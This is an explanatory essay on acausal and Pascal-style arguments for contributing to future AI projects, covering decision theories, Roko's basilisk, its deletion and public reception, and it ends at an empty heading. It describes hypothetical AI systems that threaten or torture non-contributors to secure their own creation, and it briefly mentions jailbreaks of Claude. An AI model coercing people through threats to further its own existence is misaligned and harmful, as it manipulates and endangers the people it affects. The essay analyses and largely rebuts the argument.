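# Acausal Arguments and Pascal-Style Wagers for Contributing to Future AI Projects

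## Decision theory for choices that others can predict

An acausal argument for contributing to a future AI project is an argument that you should give money, work or publicity to the project now, because an advanced system, once it exists, could reward the people who helped or punish those who held back. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, from a 2010 forum post. The system's actions cannot cause earlier events, so the argument raises the question of whether a system that does not yet exist can give you a reason to contribute today.

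People who answer yes combine two ideas. The first is that choices made at different times can depend on each other even though neither causes the other. The second, familiar from Pascal's wager on the existence of God, is that a very large stake can justify acting on a very small probability. The first idea comes from decision theory, the study of what an agent should do given her beliefs and aims, and was developed through a few puzzles in which someone predicts an agent's choice before she makes it.

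### Expected utility

Decision theorists compare acts by their expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. To get an act's expected utility, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a raffle ticket costs $10 and carries a one-in-five chance of $100. If dollars measure utility, buying the ticket has an expected utility of 0.2 × $90 + 0.8 × (−$10) = $10. Not buying has an expected utility of zero, so buying is the better choice.

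Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, write the rule in a form close to this:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o occurs if the agent does a. The rival theories share this formula but differ in how they define that "if".

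In an example from the same paper, a sensible woman may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you learn that she took the $1, you will guess that she had a good reason (maybe a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000). But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, with everything around her the same, she would have been $99 poorer.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act you would most like to learn you had chosen, given everything that act is evidence for. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects are best in expectation. If x is what the agent has observed, an EDT agent maximises E[U | a, x] and a CDT agent maximises E[U | do(a), x]. The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside, so that only the things it causally affects change. The two expressions agree for the raffle, because buying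 a ticket is no evidence about the draw. They can differ when an act is evidence about something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard case of this kind in 1969. You stand in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. Before going away, a predictor with a record of 99 per cent accuracy put the million in box B if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

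| | She expected one box | She expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes. Her choice cannot change what the predictor did earlier, so she assigns some probability p to box B being full and holds it fixed while she compares the acts. Box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so the CDT agent nearly always finds box B empty.

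An EDT agent takes only box B, because she calculates the expected value of each act using the probability that box B is full given that act. If she takes only box B, it is 99 per cent likely to be full, so the expected value is $990,000. If she takes both boxes, box B is 99 per cent likely to be empty, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The predictor need not be anywhere near this good. Let q be her accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. An EDT agent takes one box when

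q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which simplifies to 2q − 1 > 0.001, or q > 0.5005. An accuracy above 50.05 per cent is enough, and that is hardly better than a coin toss. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two sums: put $1 billion in box B and it drops to 50.00005 per cent. Strictly speaking, overall accuracy is not even what counts. What counts is the gap between the chance of a full box given that you take one and the chance given that you take two. With the original sums, any gap above a tenth of a percentage point will do. So a would-be contributor who follows EDT has to take very weak correlations seriously once somebody describes a large enough reward.

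### The prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy

The oddity of Newcomb's problem also arises without a predictor, in a prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use the four sums in the table above, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

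Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, in another room with the same information. A CDT agent still defects, because her choice has no effect on the copy's. The copy reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure.

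If the players are deterministic programs with identical inputs, they cannot choose differently. Their choices show acausal dependence, a connection between two agents' choices that comes from prediction, similarity or shared logic, where neither choice causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly confident that the other will too, though no signal passes between them. A coincidence creates no such connection. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other's color.

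Software, unlike people, can meet exact copies of itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a game between two copies of a language model with the same weights and prompt. If both cooperate, each earns a point, and if both defect, neither earns anything. If they differ, the defector gains two points and the cooperator loses one. The copies choose at random but share the same probability c of cooperating, so each one's expected score is c² − c(1 − c) + 2c(1 − c) = c. Each copy therefore does better the more inclined the model is to cooperate, even though either copy would gain a point by defecting if the other's choice stayed fixed. The link between the copies thus matters even when their choices are partly random. It is harder to say how much of that link remains between agents with different designs, such as a human contributor and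 a future AI system.

### Logical decision theories

Critics of EDT point to cases where an act is evidence of something bad that it does not cause. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. This seems to be a mistake, since she gives up a pleasure without changing whether she has the lesion.

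Defenders of EDT have a decent reply, called the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making you want to smoke, then noticing the want is already evidence that you have the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the case is confused and would like philosophers to stop using it. They prefer one in which an agent may take $1 or $100, and a cosmic ray has a tiny chance of flipping her choice, after which she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. An EDT agent who is nearly certain that she will take the $1 turns down the $100, because taking it would be a sign that a ray has struck her.

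In 2010 Yudkowsky proposed a test that separates the lesion case from the predictor case. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would sign a contract that binds her to take one box, because signing causes the predictor to fill box B. She would refuse a contract that binds her not to smoke, because signing it would do nothing for her health. The cases differ because only the predictor works from a model of the agent's reasoning. Three related theories, often grouped as logical decision theories, build on that difference.

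Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory that year. Its agent treats her choice as the result of a computation and asks what would happen if that computation had a different result everywhere anyone runs or predicts it. Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory a year earlier. Its agent uses the beliefs she held before observing anything to choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do on each observation she might make. In functional decision theory (FDT), from the 2017 paper, the agent asks which output of her decision function would yield the best outcome.

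| Theory | What the agent varies in imagination | What she holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Her act and its physical effects | Everything else, including predictions already made |
| Evidential | Her act and all that it is evidence about | What she has observed |
| Timeless | The result of her computation, with every copy and prediction of it | Facts that do not depend on that result |
| Updateless | Her whole policy, with whatever depends on it | The beliefs she had before observing |
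| Functional | The output of her decision function, with every copy and prediction of it | Facts that do not depend on that output |

The last three theories are not sharply distinct. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) note in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that the updateless and functional theories are hard to compare because they lack full formal definitions, although both seem intended to capture the same kind of dependence.

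In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as an EDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, but reasons differently. She imagines her decision function outputting "two boxes", and since the predictor modelled that function, she imagines the prediction changing with it. She doesn't believe in backward causation, but she won't imagine her own output changing while an accurate model of it stays the same. In the smoking case nothing modelled her, so she holds the probability of cancer fixed and smokes. She also cooperates with her copy.

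### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

The word "updateless" makes a further difference when you can see into both boxes. The predictor now fills box B if and only if she predicts that you would take it alone on seeing it full. You see the million in box B and must decide whether to leave the $1,000 behind.

CDT and EDT agents both say no. The million is in plain view, so the choice is between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is no longer evidence of anything worse. An updateless agent goes back to the comparison she would have made before looking. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, the two policies that matter are worth:

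- take only box B if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- take both boxes whatever you see: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The updateless agent adopts the policy worth $990,010 and keeps to it even when she can see that the box is full. A CDT or EDT agent would gladly have committed to that policy in advance if given the chance. The updateless agent acts as if she had made that commitment, so she gives up $1,000 that she can see.

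MacDermott and colleagues show that a theory can require ignoring your observations in this way without recognising logical dependence, and vice versa. They give verdicts for all six combinations.

| | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT that updates on observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
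| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent using updateless CDT chooses a decision rule instead of an act. The predictor studied that rule, so the rule causally affects whether the million is there. But changing the agent's rule would not physically change its copy's rule, so cooperating with the copy requires logical dependence.

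A less artificial story has the same structure. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy will take you to town if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 once you arrive, when she can no longer make you. Once in town, CDT and EDT agents would see no benefit in paying, so the driver, foreseeing this, leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so the driver takes it to town.

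The future system in an argument for contributing is in the traveller's position. By the time it could reward contributors, their contributions would already have had their effects, and giving rewards would use resources. A system that reasoned by plain CDT or EDT would keep those resources unless the rewards had further useful effects or its builders had bound it beforehand to give them. The contributor is more like the driver, who can follow CDT and still offer the lift, provided she can tell that the traveller will pay. The argument therefore depends largely on how the system would decide and how well a contributor could foresee that decision.

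### The dispute among philosophers

Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, included Newcomb's problem in its late 2020 survey of academic philosophers. Its *Survey Results* show that 39 per cent of the 1,071 who answered accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31 per cent favoured one box, and about as many gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Of the 48 respondents who work on decision theory, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 21 per cent one. Respondents chose between boxes rather than theories, so the one-box share includes people with quite different reasons. EDT is probably the most common reason, since *Newcomb's Problem*, a book review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, names evidentialism and causalism as the two leading approaches.

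The case for CDT starts from the idea that to act is to make a difference, and that you do this by causing things. By the time you choose, Box B is already full or empty, and a friend who could see inside it would tell you to take both boxes in either case. Defenders of CDT accept that people who take one box end up richer, but answer that those people had better options to begin with. The two-boxer typically faced a choice between $1,000 and nothing, and chose the $1,000. The one-boxer faced a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and took the smaller sum. On this view, which the philosopher James Joyce has defended, the predictor rewards irrationality, and you could construct a similar puzzle to reward any foolish habit.

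Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what you will do, not to how you decide, and that anyone can take one box. That seems right as far as it goes. They would also settle the matter by asking which agents gain the most utility on average. A defender of CDT can fairly object that this measure is not neutral, because it compares people who faced boxes with different contents. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same kind of objection to the argument that taking two boxes is better whatever the predictor did. That argument holds the prediction fixed while the choice varies, and whether to do so is in dispute.

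Two objections to CDT do not depend on that measure. First, to defend defecting against an exact copy of herself, a CDT agent has to give weight to outcomes in which two identical programs with identical inputs do different things, even though she knows those outcomes are impossible. Second, CDT recommends its own replacement, since an agent who follows it and expects to meet predictors should alter herself now so that she will later take one box. Joyce and the philosopher Simon Burgess accept this and hold that it can be rational to want to be an agent who will later choose irrationally. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for procedures that recommend their own use.

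FDT has a serious problem of its own, because it requires reasoning about impossibilities. What a function outputs on a given input is a matter of logic, so asking "what if my decision function gave a different output?" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning. Their formula needs a diagram of what depends on what, which they draw by hand for each puzzle. Experiments can in principle supply the diagram for causal dependence. For logical dependence, MacDermott and colleagues write that nobody can yet say how an agent would find out what she needs to know, "even in principle". They suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute, since it needs only ordinary correlations. The gap matters little with an exact copy or a stipulated predictor, because the puzzle specifies what depends on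 what. A person deciding whether to pay for a machine that nobody has designed yet has no such specification, and no record of similar cases from which to estimate a correlation.

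## Roko's argument of 2010, its premises and its reception

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which applied this sort of decision theory to people who were giving money to reduce the dangers of AI. The day before, he had written about some donors to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted to give so much that their partners threatened to leave them. The new post proposed a solution to their predicament. It also contained the paragraph that later became famous as Roko's basilisk.

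*Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, preserves the paragraph. Roko imagined a "positive singularity", a rapid growth of machine intelligence that turns out well for humanity and leaves a single AI system in control. That system, he wrote, might have committed itself to punish potential donors who had known about existential risks (threats of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) and had given less than 100 per cent of their disposable income to reducing them. The punishment would be torture, perhaps of a simulated copy of the person. The system would not need to make this commitment at a particular time, because it would act on the policy it would have chosen in advance, like the updateless agent who leaves the $1,000 behind.

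Roko argued that people who had never thought about existential risk had nothing to fear, because a threat cannot influence someone who does not foresee it. The likely victims were people already trying to help, "say, the least generous half" of them. He added that anyone who gave more to escape the penalty would become an even more likely target.

Roko's proposed solution was to buy a lottery ticket. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a ticket wins in some branch. Roko suggested that if she has firmly resolved to give any winnings to AI research, she has kept her side of the bargain for the price of the ticket.

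### Why a benevolent system would make threats

Roko was writing about a system with good intentions. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal for a future superintelligence. A system with this goal would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and act where those wishes agreed, rather than simply obey people's present wishes. Yudkowsky hoped such a system could pursue human goals and still leave room for moral progress. He soon described the proposal as obsolete, but people on LessWrong were still discussing it as a plan in 2010.

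Roko expected such a system to make threats because it would reason as a utilitarian and accept harm to a few people for the sake of a larger total benefit. About 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent superintelligence could presumably prevent many of those deaths. If a threat brought the system into existence a week earlier, it might save as many as a million lives. The suffering of a few thousand donors could look acceptable by comparison. Roko agreed that this would be unjust, but he thought it was exactly the kind of injustice that utilitarians accept.

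This step is weak because CEV is supposed to follow what people would want on reflection, and most people do not want a world in which a machine tortures donors for giving too little. Yudkowsky put the probability that a system with properly human values would do this at about zero. To get his result, Roko has to assume that people would, on reflection, judge outcomes only by adding up benefits and harms, with no separate objection to torture.

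Retellings usually leave out Roko's conclusion, which was that nobody should build a system with this goal. Rob Bensinger tried to correct this in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). When a commenter called Gerard objected that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the institute's gates rather than more money, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that ruled out penalties for people who reduce existential risk. Bensinger points out that someone who accepts that a system with a certain goal would punish non-donors may decide to donate if they think the system is coming anyway, or to oppose the system if they find the result intolerable.

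Bensinger is right about Roko's main conclusion, but the post also included a lottery scheme for donors to use in the meantime, which makes sense only if the threat is already a reason to comply. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was carrying out the scheme, he answered "sure". So the original post already contained an argument for contributing, even though Roko hoped that a change of design would make it unnecessary.

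### Alice and Bob

An example with two agents illustrates the decision theory behind the post. Alice is alive now, and Bob is a program that has not yet been run. Alice has read Bob's source code and knows that Bob will do things she likes if she has left it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. If she is certain that somebody will one day run Bob, she seems to have a reason to pay, although Bob does not exist yet.

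Whether Bob would carry out the threat depends on how Bob makes decisions. Suppose that Alice's money is worth 1,000 units to Bob and that punishing her would leave Bob 50 units worse off. If Bob follows causal decision theory, it does not punish Alice once she has kept her money, because doing so would achieve nothing and lose Bob 50 units. Alice can see this in Bob's code, so she keeps the money.

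If Bob follows timeless or updateless decision theory, it can take into account that Alice has worked through its code. In doing so she has run something like a copy of Bob in her head, so her prediction and Bob's conduct depend on each other, much like the choices of two copies in a prisoner's dilemma. Bob then compares whole policies:

| Bob's policy | Alice's response | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|
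| Never punish | She keeps the money | 0 |
| Punish if she keeps the money | She gives in and pays | 1,000 |
| Punish if she keeps the money | She ignores threats and keeps it | −50 |

If Alice gives in to threats, Bob's threat earns him 1,000 and he never has to spend the 50. If she ignores threats, Bob does better not to make them, which is why Yudkowsky advises people to ignore this kind of blackmail.

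In this case, Alice has the exact code of a program from the future and is certain that it will run. Yudkowsky doubts that any human knows enough about a future superintelligence to be in her position. Someone also has to write Bob, and if Alice and her contemporaries do, they can leave the threat out, which is roughly what Roko recommended.

### The argument in five premises

To get from Roko's scenario to the conclusion that you should contribute, you need five premises:

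1. An advanced system that would benefit from people's help in creating it may come to exist.
2. The system's conduct and your present choice depend on each other, although the system cannot cause anything in its past.
3. Once it exists, the system would follow through, by punishing people who held back or rewarding people who helped.
4. The penalty or reward is so large that it outweighs the small probability that the first three premises are all true.
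5. No rival possibility, such as a system that punishes contributors, cancels your reason to contribute.

Therefore, you should contribute now.

The acausal dependence in this argument is meant to explain why a system without a grudge would punish anybody after the donations had already had their effect. It is not needed to explain how donating could protect you. If you donate today and a future system checks the records, your donation causes the system to spare you in the ordinary way. If the system held a grudge against everyone who had not donated, premise 3 would be true without premise 2, and even a follower of causal decision theory would have a reason to give.

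Premise 4 requires a probability for the harm. A few months after the episode, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas, and he put the probability at "1/500 type numbers". At those odds, a donation is worth making if the harm it averts is more than 500 times as bad as the loss of the money. Torture could easily be that bad, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether 1 in 500 is a sensible estimate.

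It seems much too high. RationalWiki's article lists about a dozen conditions that the argument requires, including that this particular system comes into existence, that it can reconstruct a close copy of you, and that it has no better use for the resources. If nine conditions each had an even chance given the ones before it, the probability that all nine hold would be 1 in 512, and an even chance is generous for several of them.

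Roko's post offered no defence of premise 5. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky said that you could just as reasonably imagine an opposing system. In 2020, Roko himself said that the argument fails because other gods are possible, which is the usual objection to Pascal's wager.

### A version without benevolence

In a later LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the pseudonymous Horosphere grants that the system Roko described is unlikely to exist and replaces it with a simpler one. This system does not follow CEV and need not care about anyone's welfare. It has some goal that it can pursue only if it exists, and it reasons that people will be more likely to help create it if they expect it to punish non-contributors. Adopting a policy of punishing non-contributors would therefore lead it to exist in a larger share of possible worlds.

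This makes premise 1 easier to accept. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it by existing, so the argument no longer needs a particular moral theory. This also removes Roko's remedy of asking designers to choose a different goal, since such a system might come about because its designers failed to give it the goal they intended.

The new version also changes what you would have to do. Roko's donors were supposed to pay for reducing existential risk. Horosphere concludes that a rational person who took the threat seriously would speed up AI progress, and suggests that an AI safety researcher in this position might resign. The two versions thus imply nearly opposite conduct, which is already a reason to doubt premise 5.

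Horosphere answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that you would need to understand only the short train of thought that leads to the threat, because most of the system's other thinking would not affect whether it punishes you. But a system could go through the same train of thought and then decline to act on it. Horosphere accepts that a system using evidential decision theory might do this, and replies that under a logical decision theory the human would then have been wrong to find the reasoning sound. That reply does not help someone who cannot tell which kind of system she is dealing with, or whether her version of the reasoning is sound.

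The post cites the many people disturbed by the argument as evidence that threats would be worth making. Their distress does suggest that some people would change their behaviour if they believed in the threat. But the belief can have that effect whether or not the system ever punishes anybody, so their distress lends little support to premise 3.

Horosphere also argues that a probability of 0.1 per cent would be enough, because nothing matters more to a person than avoiding sufficiently painful torture. A commenter replied that extreme suffering has to be likely enough, as well as bad enough, to outweigh everything else. As a test, the commenter proposed writing a program that maximises its utility and reasons its way into being open to acausal blackmail, then checking every step. The program would at least show where the reasoning relies on something the agent could not know.

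The post ends by observing that LessWrong users agree that the argument fails but disagree about why. Horosphere takes this as a sign that the question is still open. It is open in the sense that nobody has a proof, but the disagreement supports the argument less than the post suggests. If four independent objections each had only an even chance of refuting the argument, the chance that none of them did would be 1 in 16.

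### The deletion and what followed

Yudkowsky reacted furiously to Roko's post. He called Roko an idiot and told him in capital letters that distant superintelligences have a motive to blackmail people only if people think about them in sufficient detail. Within four hours he had deleted the post and its comments. In a notice, he claimed that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and banned further discussion.

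One commenter had compared the idea to the "basilisk" in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", an image that kills anyone who looks at it. By early 2011 LessWrong users were calling it Roko's basilisk. The ban lasted until October 2015. For much of that time moderators removed comments on the subject, including many that argued against it, which made the counterarguments harder for worried people to find.

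In 2014 Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation on Reddit. He said he had never believed a system based on CEV would torture people who had heard of Roko's idea, but he had worried that some other variant might work. He thought of the post as a possible information hazard, a piece of information that harms the people who learn it, and saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. He was also shocked that Roko, who apparently thought the danger was real, had published it anyway. Yudkowsky admitted he had handled the matter foolishly, and he has called removing the post "a huge mistake".

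This explanation fits Yudkowsky's original comments reasonably well, since even in 2010 he doubted that anyone had the detailed knowledge a real threat would require. But he also warned in those comments that Roko might have given superintelligences a stronger motive to do terrible things. Outsiders who read that and then saw the topic disappear had some excuse for thinking that Yudkowsky took the argument seriously.

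Most LessWrong users do not seem to have accepted Roko's argument. Bensinger writes that commenters promptly rejected its main points, both as a reason to support AI safety work and as a reason to oppose it. Some complained that just reading the post had put them in greater danger. Gwern Branwen, a long-standing member of the site, thought only a few users took the idea very seriously.

Because LessWrong had banned discussion of the argument, RationalWiki became the main source on it for several years. Its editors presented the argument as a futurist Pascal's wager that might persuade people to support or fund certain AI projects. Bensinger suspects that other sites copied this description and made it seem more authoritative than it was. In July 2014, David Auerbach brought the story to a larger audience with a Slate article headlined "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".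 Auerbach described LessWrong users as "freaked out" but, Bensinger complains, did not say how many of them believed the argument.

Popular versions of the argument tend to describe the punishment without the reasoning behind it. *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, an article in The Conversation, presents a choice between building a machine that makes us obsolete and risking eternal punishment for refusing. The singer Grimes included a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a 2015 music video. She later released a song with a joke in the press release that future AI rulers would look kindly on anyone who listened to it.

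Others use the episode against LessWrong. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a 2020 blog post, calls the idea basically a meme for mocking the site and adds that it is unclear how seriously people there took it. Another blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, brings up the basilisk in an attack on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. It calls the basilisk "unhinged" and stresses that it came from Yudkowsky's website. Roko's post did appear there, but Yudkowsky did not write it and rejected its conclusion.

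The anthropologist Beth Singler took the religious comparison more seriously in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). She treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, in which people who consider themselves secular hold commitments that take a religious form. She argues that the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, and that expecting the singularity to be a being with its own aims resembles believing in a god. She finds this striking in a community that prided itself on rationality and derided religion. Her analysis may help explain why the idea gripped some readers, but the argument's resemblance to a religious one does not show that its premises are false.

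### Distress and influence on conduct

Evidence that the idea distressed people goes back to the original post, in which Roko reported that someone at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares about it. Editors at RationalWiki say they wrote their article because frightened LessWrong readers were emailing them for help. Years later, in the LessWrong thread *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a newcomer who admitted to being caught in an anxiety loop asked for concrete counterarguments and was advised to take a deep breath and step back from the problem. Another post, *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, is mainly for readers who are scared, and suggests that some of them may already be anxious and have fastened on the idea as a justification for their anxiety.

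The only figures on anxiety about the basilisk come from a 2016 survey that asked current and former LessWrong users whether they had ever felt any.

| Anxiety about the basilisk | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Never felt any | 79.4% | 1,275 |
| Felt some, but as a person who worries about everything | 11.8% | 189 |
| Felt some, without that qualification | 8.8% | 142 |

The respondents chose to take part, so the proportions may not hold for the whole community. People can also feel anxious about an argument without believing it. Still, the survey is good evidence that some members of the community were troubled and that not all were terrified.

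There is less evidence that the argument has changed what people do. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, the blogger after whom the Zizians are named, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. The paper quoted her blog, where she had written that "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. This is close to the reverse of Roko's threat, because hostile systems would be punishing her for trying to help humanity, which would give her a reason to stop. The report is evidence that the idea preoccupied her, but it would take much more evidence to show that it explains the group's conduct.

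Horosphere wrote in a reply to a commenter that they would not contribute to research on making AI safe, even if they could, because of the basilisk. They seem to have since withdrawn many of their replies, so this may not be their present view. Here too, the fear discouraged support for the cause that Roko's donors were supporting.

Nobody seems to have documented a donation to an AI project made out of fear that a future system would punish the donor. Bensinger noted in 2015 that the people who described the argument as a fundraising tactic never cited a case of anyone using it that way. The closest thing on record is Roko's one-word answer about the lottery tickets. But a frightened donor would have little reason to disclose her motive, so there may be unreported cases.

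## Whether a present choice and a future system's conduct depend on each other

A contribution can bring you a reward or keep you from a penalty only if it changes your chance of receiving either. Premise 2 of Roko's argument is that your choice and the system's conduct depend on each other, although the system cannot affect its own past. People who discuss this premise have several connections in mind, some of which are ordinary cause and effect.

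### The contributor's condition

Suppose a contribution costs you c and a payment from the future system would be worth V to you. Let r1 be the chance that the system pays you if you contribute, and r0 the chance that it pays you if you don't. Contributing is worth r1 × V − c and holding back is worth r0 × V, so you should contribute if

(r1 − r0) × V > c

For a threat, V is the value of escaping the penalty, and r1 and r0 are your chances of escaping it.

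If you are considering a $1,000 gift and the payoff is worth $10 million, r1 has to exceed r0 by more than 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. A benevolent system that made everybody rich would pay you whether or not you gave, so your gift would gain you nothing, however likely the payment was. But if the system paid 3 in 10,000 contributors and 1 in 10,000 other people, and the gift itself made that difference, you would gain $2,000 in expectation for your $1,000.

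Your chance of payment, whether or not you contribute, depends on the chance that the system ever exists. If that chance is 1 in 100 whatever you do, contributing has to raise your chance of payment by more than 1 in 100 in the worlds where the system exists.

The meaning of r1 and r0 depends on the decision theory. A CDT agent takes r1 to be P(paid | do(contribute), x), where x is again what the agent has observed, and an EDT agent takes it to be P(paid | contribute, x). An FDT agent takes it to be the probability of payment if her decision function were to output "contribute". Each agent reads r0 the same way, with "hold back" in place of "contribute".

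Suppose you knew that the system would reward contributors and non-contributors at the rates above. Whether the gap of 2 in 10,000 gave you a reason to contribute would depend on your decision theory and on what caused the gap.

| Why contributors do better | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system reads a record of the gift | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| A common cause makes people likelier both to give and to be paid | 0 | Up to 2 in 10,000 | 0 |
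| The system never sees the gift but predicts it from a model of your reasoning | 0 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| The system and you decide by the same reasoning | 0 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

### Shares, records and built-in rewards

In a LessWrong discussion about whether a future AI would repay its builders, one commenter asked why anyone called this acausal. If you buy shares in a company that builds an AI, and the AI then earns money for the shareholders, you contribute first and the reward comes later. The commenter thought the same was true of someone who wants to help build an AI because they expect it to conquer the world and give all its wealth to its builders.

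Another user replied that shareholders can count on their money because a legal system enforces their rights. Courts let people make binding commitments even though people can't show each other proofs about their own source code. A system that doesn't exist yet can't sign a contract, and by the time it exists, the builders have already helped it. The user suggested that it might still reward them through acausal trade, in which each party does what the other wants because each predicts the other. The user admitted that this explanation strictly holds only with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power.

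The first commenter had a simpler explanation. People design tools to do certain things, so they could design an AI to reward its builders. They could even build Roko's punisher out of fear that someone else would build one first and punish them. The commenter had no strong reason to think anybody would do that, and wanted to know what acausal trade added to this model.

Acausal trade adds something only in a fairly narrow range of cases. A CDT agent can already take into account a reward that comes from shares, from a rule the designers have built in, or from a system that values gratitude, as well as a penalty from a system with a grudge. You need acausal trade to explain a reward from a system that has no such rule or preference, that nobody can hold to a promise, and that rewards you because you foresaw that it would.

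Current worries about resentful AI models also belong on the causal side. *Basilisk-lite* (datawitch, 2026) reports that a few people avoid using AI because they fear future models will judge them for how they treated current ones. The harms they have in mind are small, such as abusing Claude, Anthropic's language model, or editing its memories and then using it to write code. datawitch used to swear at Claude models and use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. datawitch's present Claude agents can search an archive of these transcripts, and datawitch has sometimes asked them for their opinion of the early conversations. Replies from Mythos, a later Claude model, always condemned the jailbreaks but were milder about the swearing. datawitch thinks people greatly overstate the danger.

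Each step in this story causes the next. A person types something, an archive stores it, and a later model reads it and responds. Neither the person nor the model has to predict the other. The replies may be only limited reassurance, since these models were answering their own user about that user's behaviour. The stakes were also tiny, because a disapproving reply does the user almost no harm.

Training data provides another causal route. *I Wrote a Letter to Future AI…* describes how Kao published thanks and good wishes on a public web page so that future models would learn from them. Kao cites a 2026 study in which small test models trained on more writing about well-behaved AI had misalignment scores of 9 per cent instead of 45 per cent. If many such letters made later systems kinder, those systems would presumably be kinder to everyone. That would raise both r1 and r0 and give the letter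 writers no personal advantage, though Kao doesn't seem to be seeking one.

### Common causes

A future system might favour people who resemble its developers, perhaps because they share a profession and have read the same books. If such people also give more to AI projects, contributors will do better on average than non-contributors. But an outsider who sends $1,000 doesn't become any more like the developers. Agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) or functional decision theory (FDT) therefore ignore this correlation when deciding whether to give, just as they ignore the correlation between smoking and the lesion in the smoking lesion problem.

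Something like the tickle defence weakens an agent's reason to give under evidential decision theory (EDT). If you know that you are giving because you worked through an argument about future systems, your gift is little evidence that you share the developers' background.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* argues more generally that when you do something only for a particular reason, you learn nothing from it about people who don't care about that reason. This would be a problem for a contributor even if she had good statistics on earlier donors. Most of them presumably gave because they cared about the cause, so what happened to them would be a poor guide for someone who gives in the hope of a reward.

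### Prediction and shared reasoning

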